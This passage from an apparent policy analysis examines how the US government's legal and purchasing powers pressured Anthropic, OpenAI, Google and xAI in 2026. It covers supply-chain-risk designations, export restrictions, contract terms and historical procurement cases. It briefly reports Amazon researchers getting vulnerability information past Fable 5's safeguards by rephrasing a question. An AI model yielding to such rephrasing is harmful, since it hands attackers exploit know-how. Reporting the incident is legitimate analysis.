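A demand to test a model for longer before release would work differently. Anthropic already argues for more caution, so it might accept this for very little money, especially if its rivals had to accept it too. A developer that thought the extra testing was unnecessary would weigh the government's business against the sales it would lose by waiting, a calculation Anthropic never had to make over the two exclusions.

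## Can the government cost a developer more than the contracts it cancels?

Yes, though the most damaging acts don't depend on what the government spends with the developer. When an agency cancels an order, the developer loses that agency's payments. The government also makes and enforces the law, so it can order its contractors to stop using a model or restrict who may use the model at all. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, a Commerce Department order led the company to switch it off for every customer.

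Officials can also hurt a developer's sales without issuing any order, by publicly calling the company a security risk. All of this happened to Anthropic within a year, so its case allows a rough comparison of how much private revenue each kind of act can affect.

### What the designations required of contractors

The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, in letters dated March 3. It had never done this to an American company before, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's guide for contractors, *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

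The first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers purchases for national security systems, such as those the military uses for intelligence, weapons or commanding its forces. The secretary can exclude a supplier from those purchases after finding in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A clause in many defense contracts then requires the contractor to "mitigate supply chain risk" in what it supplies.

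The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers much more of a contractor's business because it applies to nearly all information technology, including software that contains a banned product. The contract clause that enforces it also applies to every subcontractor. Contractors must check a government website for new exclusion orders at least every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" into their own supply chains. A company that finds it has used a banned product on a contract has three business days to report it and ten to explain how it will fix the problem. It can also ask for a waiver.

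| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Products covered | Information technology for national security systems | Nearly all information technology |
| Court ruling in 2026 | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

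Neither law authorized the ban on all business with Anthropic that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on February 27. The clauses apply only to work on federal contracts, and Mayer Brown points out that the department didn't claim in its letters that they covered commercial contracts. A company that builds both fighter jets and airliners could keep using Claude on the airliners and could keep selling to Anthropic.

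That last freedom may have mattered more than any federal contract, because a developer can survive losing some customers but can't sell its models without data centers to run them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing, and all three also work for the Defense Department. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft on cloud computing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If Hegseth's announcement had taken effect as written, each supplier would have had to choose between Anthropic and the department.

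In practice, the formal designations can also reach beyond defense work because the boundary of that work is unclear. For example, a contractor might break the rule by using a payroll or accounting tool that runs on Claude, or a general office program that includes it, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. Contractors across the defense industry have received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and the commentary says some are likely to drop Anthropic entirely.

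Dropping Claude would be a sensible choice for a company that earns most of its money from the military. Its Claude subscription is a small expense, while an incorrect certification could lose it a contract. Anthropic's indirect loss therefore depends less on what the department used to pay Anthropic than on how many of its private customers sell to the department and how cautious their lawyers are.

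### How two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin set aside the § 3252 designation on August 27. She held that the law covers adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system, not a supplier that enforces its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the department had violated the First Amendment by acting on "a desire to make a public example" of the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

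The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the question under this law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges therefore did not need to disagree with Lin about the other law.

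The judges relied partly on practical evidence. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after installation. But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

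The two courts disagree most about motive. Lin found retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit majority saw an ordinary contract dispute. It noted that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety, and acted only when Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use term.

Anthropic also argued that the designation harmed it more than an ordinary cancellation would have, by branding it a national security threat. The majority was skeptical, noting that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The judges added that canceling the contract and giving the same reasons would have stigmatized Anthropic just as much. If they are right, some of the reputational damage comes from the government's leverage as a buyer, because any customer can explain publicly why it is leaving. But an ordinary cancellation doesn't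 make thousands of other companies search their software for the supplier's products.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction officials dislike.

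The National Law Review commentary applies the same logic to everyday software companies, which might also qualify as a risk if they send out updates or can cut off customers for not paying. So might every frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls the decision troubling and argues that it leaves contractors more uncertain.

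On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The company also says Congress wrote the law with hostile foreign suppliers in mind (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among the outsiders who supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

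On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse the request for the full court to take the case, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

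The § 4713 designation remains in force. It doesn't bar civilian agencies from using Claude, but it means Anthropic's win in California changes little for defense contractors. The government "only had to win once", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it, and the surviving designation covers more products than the one Lin set aside.

### What Anthropic told investors about its reputation

Anthropic said in its prospectus that the president's order, the designation and the June export restrictions had already affected its business. It warned that government actions like these could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors however the disputes end, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

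A business customer that doesn't believe Anthropic is dangerous may still hesitate if it thinks the government might interfere again. According to Nolan, customers may demand extra contract protections, which could include a right to cancel early or compensation if a model becomes unavailable. Such terms cost a developer money even when the customer stays. A partner that builds products on Claude runs a larger risk, because if it lost access, it would have to rebuild them on another model and explain the delay to its own customers.

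The company also linked its treatment by the government to its public positions on AI safety. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, says the risks in the prospectus include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, unfavorable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect staff. Of these, only the purchasing risk involves the government as a customer.

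These warnings are weak evidence that the harm has happened. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) noted that government contractors are especially likely to include them. Shareholders can also sue over a risk that a company left out. Anthropic's warnings deserve somewhat more weight than most because they describe events that had already happened.

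Investors seem to have been the least worried, since two months after the D.C. Circuit ruling they paid more per share than Anthropic had first asked. The morning after the shares began trading, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, Freedom Bunker reported. The shares were down that morning, but they had been falling since the first trades, so his remarks may have had no effect. The price recovered within two weeks.

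Michael also said that Anthropic's terms forbid using its software for battlefield management or weapons development. Anthropic says it had offered to drop every restriction except its two exclusions. Few customers who hear an official's version will check it against the court filings, and a company can't sue every time it thinks an official has described its terms unfairly.

### The June 2026 export restrictions

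Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It was the first publicly available model built on Mythos, a line of models that Anthropic had until then restricted because they were good at finding security flaws in software. A company executive said new safeguards had made Anthropic confident enough to release the model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

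On June 12, Anthropic announced that it was taking Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had imposed export restrictions that barred foreign nationals from using them. The department reportedly acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the White House that its researchers had gotten information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable 5 by rephrasing a question (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

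Anthropic told investors that it disabled the models for everyone to ensure it complied with the order. The order covered only foreign nationals, but a developer usually knows which company holds an account, not the nationality of each person using it, and many American businesses employ foreign staff. Screening every user would have taken time, and a mistake would have broken the law, so a complete shutdown was the quickest safe response. The Weiss Ratings investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports that a San Jose legal software company with Canadian developers lost access and sued, arguing that existing export rules don't cover models that customers reach over the internet.

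Security specialists also disputed the reason for the order. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the software security company Veracode, said the shutdown hurt defenders as well as attackers and complained that the government hadn't explained how it decided what was dangerous.

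The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in late June, according to Newsbeast, so they lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic then made the models available again. It had sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, and the executives' letter may have helped, but the reason for the reversal is unclear. Business Standard's report on the prospectus mentions that the restrictions were lifted without explaining why.

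Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the sales Anthropic lost, but the loss needn't have been large to exceed its defense revenue. Anthropic was taking in about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If the shutdown lasted 18 days, the longest the late-June date allows, a 4.4% drop in sales over that period would have cost it $100 million, as much as a year of its defense award at the contract ceiling. The loss could have been smaller, because the models were only three days old when they went offline and many customers could fall back on older versions of Claude.

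The effect on the company's conduct is much clearer. The Defense Department negotiated with Anthropic for months over two contract clauses, threatened it, canceled its work and still didn't get the clauses removed. The Commerce Department got a newly released model withdrawn worldwide at once.

The forecaster FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would complete its share sale by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that the company would have to tell investors that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product at short notice, and that regulators might therefore take longer to review the filing. Anthropic completed the sale in November 2026, so any delay was short.

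The order may have affected other developers too. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that it could have a "chilling effect" and make OpenAI think twice before releasing its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue. Safety advocates want this kind of change in release decisions, but the government would have caused it without buying anything.

### Why legal powers are not purchasing leverage

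The government can threaten to cancel a contract only if it buys from the developer, but it can threaten an export order whether or not it is a customer. The Commerce Department could restrict one of Meta's models as easily as one of Anthropic's, even though Meta's federal sales are negligible. The federal share of a developer's revenue therefore doesn't indicate how much an export order could hurt it.

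A supply-chain-risk designation combines the department's power as a buyer of AI with its power over its contractors. The department acts as a buyer when it removes Claude from its own systems. When it requires contractors to stop using Claude, it relies on a statute and on the money it pays those contractors, which is far more than it ever paid Anthropic. The threat of that requirement would work even against a developer that had never sold the military anything, if enough of the developer's customers were military contractors.

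Counting all of these as purchasing leverage would mislead anyone who wants to attach safety conditions to federal purchases. A GSA contracting officer can offer a better rating to a bidder that tests its models for longer, but can't impose export restrictions on one that refuses, and spending more on AI wouldn't change that. Legal orders also have limits that mostly don't apply to a customer's choices, because officials need a statute that covers the case and the companies they restrict can challenge them in court. A company can't lawfully refuse an order, though, whereas it can reject a customer's terms and accept the loss, as Anthropic did.

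The opposing view is that a company can't separate the government's two roles, because the same administration holds both sets of powers. Hegseth combined them in February, when he raised the Defense Production Act and the designation in a meeting about contract terms. After the Commerce Department's order in June, he posted that "every passing day" proved his department had been right to remove Anthropic. Roytburg's article treats the designation and the export order as two blacklistings by one opponent. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the D.C. Circuit's ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Defense Department's demands.

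An executive weighing a demand from the Defense Department would consider more than the contract at stake, and after the September ruling they have more reason to fear what might follow a refusal. An estimate based on federal sales alone will therefore understate the pressure they feel.

But that pressure doesn't come from the size of the government's purchases, because an administration willing to use its legal powers against a supplier that refuses its terms could threaten the same company if it had no federal contracts. There is also no good evidence that the export order was a response to the contract dispute, since the reported cause was Amazon's test of the model. If the two were unconnected, accepting the department's terms in February wouldn't have protected Anthropic in June. OpenAI had accepted those terms, and Linthicum still expected it to worry about the same kind of order.

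## Can a buyer with a small share of sales still change what a supplier does?

Between late February and late April 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Google accepted the any-lawful-use term that Anthropic had refused. Even if the Defense Department had spent the full ceiling of each company's award over two years, the payments would have equaled only about 3% of annual revenue at SpaceX's AI segment and less than 1% at OpenAI and Google.

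The companies seem to have accepted conditions for so little money partly because they value something else about federal work, but probably more because the conditions cost little to meet. As far as the public record shows, they changed their contracts, their paperwork and the government's own versions of their models, but not the models that everyone else uses.

### What the rivals agreed to

Under an any-lawful-use term, a military use of AI has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general, according to Defense One (2026). The companies accepted that principle, but with very different levels of protection.

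xAI signed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) appeared on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Until then Claude had been the only model on the military's classified systems. xAI gave Axios no comment, and no limits in its agreement are public. Officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, so accepting the term may have won xAI work that it couldn't have won on quality.

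OpenAI signed its contract on February 27 and published part of it the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also kept technical safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, not on a drone or other device, OpenAI operates and updates its own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor the work.

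The contract's limit on autonomous weapons is weaker than the list suggests. It bars the model from independently directing them only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limit. The published text only partly supports this. For testing rules, it cites the January 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But the limit on weapons refers only to "Department policy", with no date. In June the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

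OpenAI got more on surveillance. On March 2, after heavy criticism, it announced new language that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial suppliers. Amodei had named that kind of data as the gap in existing law. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The ban leaves open what happens when the military collects Americans' data incidentally.

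Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon in late April. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* described a deal with no exceptions for surveillance or weapons, based on a report with one anonymous source. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the agreement does say the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told her that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He found no such duty in the part of its contract that OpenAI had published.

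On May 1 the department extended the approach to more suppliers. The Department of War's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies, including Oracle, which was missing from early press reports, and allows "lawful operational use". In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking for the contracts. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether the department had offered any of them narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The answer would show how much the dispute was about the limits themselves rather than which company asked for them.

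### Why acceptance is weak evidence of purchasing leverage

OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong models when its adversaries are adopting them, and because it wanted to calm relations between the department and the AI companies. It also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic. It didn't mention revenue, though a company announcing a controversial contract would have little reason to.

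Google had changed its position before the department demanded any change. In 2018, after employees protested, it declined to renew its work on Project Maven and then pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed that pledge from its website in February 2025, five months before its defense award and almost a year before Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the any-lawful-use term. By April 2026, Google had to give up much less to accept the term than it would have in 2018.

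Refusing had also become riskier. Nolan points out that Google could defend the deal by noting that its rivals had signed and that holding out could bring legal and business risks. The obvious example was the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which was threatening mostly because of the government's legal powers. Of the three companies, only xAI accepted before the department carried out its threat to designate Anthropic, and xAI apparently had few restrictions to drop.

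Signing also drew opposition from employees and customers. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about a thousand. OpenAI faced customer boycotts of ChatGPT and lost at least one senior employee. Both companies accepted this opposition, so either federal work was worth more to them than the direct revenue, or they expected the protests to fade.

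The department also needed its new suppliers. Axios reported that the department had contacted OpenAI with "a new sense of urgency" as it prepared to lose Claude, and defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. That may be why OpenAI could reopen its contract within three days of signing.

OpenAI says it also rejected a more intrusive demand. Contract papers released to The Intercept include a clause asking for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that rarely refuses military requests. OpenAI and the department say the clause came from an early draft and isn't in the final agreement.

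The records don't settle whether OpenAI agreed to the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the version of the contract that contains the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if OpenAI did agree, the clause concerned a special military version of ChatGPT, so other users would have seen no difference.

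A company could also accept the general term but turn down particular work. In February Google withdrew from a $100 million prize contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The department signed its broader agreement with Google about two months later.

Competition among suppliers didn't persuade Anthropic to change its position. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push the company to drop its objections, but Anthropic kept both exclusions.

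### What federal work offers besides money

Classified work is valuable to a company that already has access because it is hard for others to enter. Anthropic went through an 18-month review to work on classified networks and had no competitor there until xAI signed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported that defense staff had come to favor Claude Gov because it was easy to use, and that the military was still using Claude in operations in Iran after the designation. An analyst at Georgetown University said removing it would be painful for everyone involved.

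That advantage didn't last, because the department moved most of its AI workflows off Claude within months. Eight companies are now approved for classified networks, so the department can replace any one of them more easily, which strengthens its position in the next dispute. But a place on the networks is also worth less to each supplier, because none of them has exclusive access.

Government customers also help a developer sell to other governments. When Anthropic announced its October discount, it cited a four-week pilot in Utah. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that the pilot involved 34 developers at 10 state agencies, 71% of whom said they had saved at least 20 hours. These are Anthropic's own figures. Its best example came from a state, so state buyers could partly replace the federal government as a reference customer.

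Federal contracts affect state and local sales more directly, because those governments can buy through GSA's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. One negotiation therefore gives a developer access to thousands of smaller customers. A developer that lost its GSA agreement would lose this route, although California's separate deal with Anthropic shows that a large state can buy without it.

Goodwill is the hardest benefit to measure. In an internal memo he later apologized for, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump, supported his AI policies or praised him. He wrote it hours after the break, so it is better evidence of what the company feared than of what officials thought. OpenAI's lead for national security initiatives, Caroline Zier, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon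 Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Defense suppliers often hire former officials, and her hiring suggests that OpenAI expects the relationship to matter for years.

But goodwill in one part of the government doesn't carry over reliably to another. Trump had Amodei to dinner in September 2026, the same month the appeals court upheld the Defense Department's designation. GSA signed its discount agreement with Anthropic in October, while the Defense Department was still defending the designation in court. A developer that accepted a condition to please the government as a whole couldn't be sure which officials would later give it credit.

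### What nearly free models reveal

The $1 offers look like good evidence that developers value federal customers for something other than payment. Developers used computing power and support staff to serve those customers and were paid almost nothing.

The simplest explanation is that they were seeking future sales. Federal purchasing rules warn agencies about suppliers who price below cost to win a first contract, because the buyer may depend on the product by the time the price rises. In remarks reported by FedScoop, Tillipman said this dependence had already set in with AI. She is concerned more about habit than technology, because staff build up projects and routines in one chatbot and don't want to move. She writes that agencies' present leverage "will not survive renewal".

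Events since then only partly support her. OpenAI and Anthropic started charging by the token in October, as the explanation predicts. But HHS apparently managed without Claude after Trump's order, which suggests that agencies can change suppliers when the president tells them to. It is unclear whether an agency would do so to enforce a testing requirement over its own staff's complaints.

If suppliers deal with the government mainly to win future federal sales, those sales will eventually show up in the federal share of their revenue. Even Anthropic's forecast of discounted sales to all US governments is only about 1% of its annualized revenue.

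Anthropic's discount gives a rough ceiling on what the other benefits are worth to the company. Anthropic estimates that the discount will save governments roughly $0.44 billion a year. If it could have sold all the same tokens to businesses at list price, it would be giving up that amount, about 0.7% of annualized revenue, in exchange for everything else that government customers bring. The real sacrifice must be smaller, because large businesses negotiate discounts too.

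The shortage of computing power makes that trade less attractive. If another business is waiting to pay list price for the same capacity, Anthropic earns more when an agency with a 40% discount leaves, so threatening to leave gives the agency little leverage. This holds only while demand exceeds supply, which may change before Anthropic's agreement ends in January 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to their discounts during the shortage, so they either expect it to end or think the customers are worth keeping anyway.

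### The conditions already attached to federal purchases

The government already attaches conditions to its purchases of AI models, including some on how the models answer questions. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which the White House budget office turned into purchasing rules that December. The rules require models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be neutral, without manipulating answers to favor an ideology.

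According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, agencies must put the unbiased LLM requirement into every new contract for a large language model and, where practicable, add it to existing contracts before extending them. If a supplier refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. The budget office's rules don't cover national security systems, but the office encourages agencies to apply them there.

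The Defense Department issued its own contract templates in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor may have to supply its usage policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer appears to break the rules. Program offices may adapt the language to each purchase.

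Most of this is paperwork, and frontier developers already publish much of it for other customers. The order could still have influenced their general models. OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of political bias in their models in the fall of 2025, a few months after the order. The timing is consistent with such influence, but the companies also had commercial reasons to reassure users across the political spectrum, and no developer appears to have said that it retrained a general model to meet the federal rule. A supplier can also comply by changing the model's instructions for government users, which costs far less than retraining.

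GSA's conditions cover how agencies' information is handled. GSA says its agreement with OpenAI includes its standard AI terms, which help protect government data. A developer can follow such terms for one customer without changing the model.

The Defense Department's conditions go further, but they aren't the ones safety advocates would choose. Hegseth's January order told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, according to R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. It also made delivery speed a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that suppliers must be able to deploy their latest models for the military within 30 days of public release. A developer that tests its military version separately therefore has a reason to shorten that testing.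 By contrast, the executive order that Tillipman discusses invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other trusted partners get them.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) turned the lesson officials drew from the Anthropic dispute into general policy. National security agencies must ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

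That policy may conflict with the safeguards OpenAI kept. OpenAI says it can update its filters on the military's cloud version, but a new filter that blocked a military request could count as a material change. If officials enforce the memorandum strictly, OpenAI would have to ask permission before tightening its safeguards, which would change its conduct, though only for the government's version.

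Developers already keep their government products separate from their general ones. Claude Gov followed a looser usage policy than the commercial Claude, and xAI announced a government version of Grok in July 2025. Separate versions let a company satisfy a federal buyer cheaply, without applying that buyer's conditions to other customers.

The best candidate for an exception is a set of secret safety measures that outsiders cannot examine. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the White House was working on these measures with companies, which were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. If the measures cover how developers train or contain their most capable models, this would be the kind of purchasing leverage safety advocates hope for. But the White House had shown in June that it could get a model withdrawn by order,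 so even then the contracts might not be the reason the companies cooperated.

### Chips, computers and cars

Advocates of conditions on AI purchases often point to earlier federal purchases that changed a whole industry. Three well-known examples of these purchases differ greatly in how much of the market the government controlled.

| Purchase | Federal share of the market | Condition | Who bore the cost | Result |
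|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits, 1962–1968 | 100% of US output, falling to 37% | Small, reliable circuits for missiles and spacecraft | The government, through high early prices | Prices fell by about 95% and commercial buyers took over |
| Energy Star computers, from 1993 | Probably under 10% of US sales | Low power use when idle | Manufacturers, but the cost was small | Most new models complied by the end of the decade |
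| Cars with airbags, mid-1980s | About 0.05% of US car sales | A driver's airbag in about 5,000 cars | The government, probably several hundred dollars per car | Ford gained experience, but regulation brought general adoption |

The first integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one chip, were too expensive for ordinary products. The military wanted them for the Minuteman II missile and NASA for the Apollo guidance computer, because both needed light, reliable electronics. In *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the economist John Tilton gives the average price of a circuit as $50 in 1962 and $2.33 in 1968. Over those years US output rose from $4 million to $312 million, and the defense market's share of it, which in his figures includes space, fell from 100% to 37%.

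Federal spending on the chips grew about 29-fold while the federal share shrank by almost two-thirds. The government had the most influence when its spending was lowest, because there were hardly any other customers. It also asked for something manufacturers wanted to make anyway. The chips' reliability and falling price attracted commercial buyers, so meeting the government's needs prepared suppliers for a bigger market.

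Frontier AI in 2026 looks more like the chip industry after its commercial market had taken off. Businesses and consumers already pay developers tens of billions of dollars a year, while federal agencies started buying late and in small amounts. Governments could still have an early buyer's advantage with specialized products. OpenAI has given selected US agencies and allied partners access to its GPT-Rosalind model for public health and biodefense. If governments become the main customers for such a model, they could shape how OpenAI builds and tests it, but that influence wouldn't automatically extend to ChatGPT.

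The Energy Star case is the most encouraging for a small buyer. The Environmental Protection Agency launched the label in 1992 for computers and monitors that switch to a low-power state when idle. In April 1993 President Clinton's Executive Order 12845 told agencies to buy computers, monitors and printers that qualified, with exceptions for reasons such as cost or availability. The government was the largest single buyer of computers, but businesses and households bought most of them.

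Manufacturers could meet Energy Star's 30-watt limit for idle computers with power-saving methods they had already developed for laptops. Making two versions of a desktop would probably have cost more than making every model comply. Companies buying computers for their offices could also ask for the label without writing their own technical standard. How much the federal order added is uncertain, because large manufacturers had joined the program before Clinton signed it. The energy savings were smaller than the sales figures suggest, since many computers ran with the power-saving feature turned off.

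GSA ordered only about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag for the federal fleet, at a time when Americans bought around 11 million new cars a year and Ford sold about 2 million of them. Even if the airbags had added $1,000 to the price of each car, they would have added only $5 million to the order. Ford could accept because GSA was paying for the airbags and Ford didn't have to put them in any other car.

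GSA's order for 5,000 cars showed that a manufacturer could fit airbags to an inexpensive car on a production line, and Ford went on to offer them to other customers. But airbags became standard in all new cars because of federal requirements. In July 1984 the Transportation Department issued a rule that phased in automatic crash protection, which carmakers could provide with airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s.

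### When a small federal buyer can succeed

The computer and car purchases worked for different reasons. Energy Star was cheap enough to apply to every computer, while airbags were expensive, so the government ordered them in only a few thousand cars and paid for them. Conditions on AI models have to work in one of these two ways, because the government's share of the AI market is smaller than its share of the chip market was in 1962.

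Documentation, incident reports and access for outside testers fit the Energy Star pattern best. They cost a developer little compared with training a model, and one set of documents can serve every customer. OpenAI already supports federal testing of advanced models, and in October it backed a requirement in California for shutdown controls and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. OpenAI would therefore put up little resistance to a similar federal condition. The condition might mainly make binding what the company was already prepared to do, which would still be useful if the company later changed its mind.

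A purchasing condition spreads more easily when other buyers can copy it. Energy Star gave every buyer the same label to ask for, but federal AI buying has no equivalent. The Defense Department lets its offices adapt the unbiased-AI language, other agencies write their own clauses, and California negotiates for itself. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, told a George Mason University webinar that fragmented purchasing leaves the government with different terms and less leverage, FedScoop reported. OneGov could supply a common standard, since state and local governments can buy through the same agreements, but GSA has used it mostly to get lower prices.

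The buyer also needs a credible alternative supplier. The Defense Department could drop Anthropic because xAI and OpenAI were willing to take its place. The department then signed with enough companies to avoid depending on any one of them. A civilian agency that wanted longer safety testing would need at least one frontier developer willing to do it. If none agreed, the agency would have to drop the condition or do without the models.

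Longer testing before release doesn't fit the Energy Star pattern, because it delays the model for every customer. The airbag purchase suggests a more modest approach. An agency could pay for extended testing of the version it buys and publish the method, the cost and the faults it found. One contract wouldn't make a developer delay its public models, but it would give lawmakers evidence about whether a general rule was practical.

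## How large would the federal stake have to be to change training or release decisions?

Losing federal business would probably cost Anthropic more than releasing every new model a month late only if agencies were buying several billion dollars' worth of Claude a year. Anthropic's own forecast implies sales of about $0.67 billion a year to all US governments. Some other conditions, such as publishing a safety document, cost so little that a developer might accept them for a tiny contract.

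### The decision rule

A developer that cares only about money meets a federal condition when it expects to lose more by refusing than by complying. If it refuses, it could lose the profit on its federal sales (D) and the profit from other customers who leave because of what the government did (I). It could also lose the strategic value of federal work (S), such as access to classified networks or a better chance at later contracts. It weights those losses by the probability that the government carries out its threat (p) and compares the result with the compliance cost (C):

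**p × (D + I + S) > C**

Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year in profit from agencies, expects to lose another $20 million from nervous customers if the government acts against it, and values its federal connections at $30 million. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that the government will act, refusing a condition has an expected cost of $60 million. It would accept a condition that costs $40 million and refuse one that costs $80 million.

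The rule needs an adjustment because a developer can lose its federal business even after complying. If the developer puts that chance at 20%, complying lowers its risk only from 60% to 20%, and the threat is worth 40% of $100 million, or $40 million. Trump's order gave Anthropic no way to regain its federal business, so complying would probably have lowered the company's risk only slightly.

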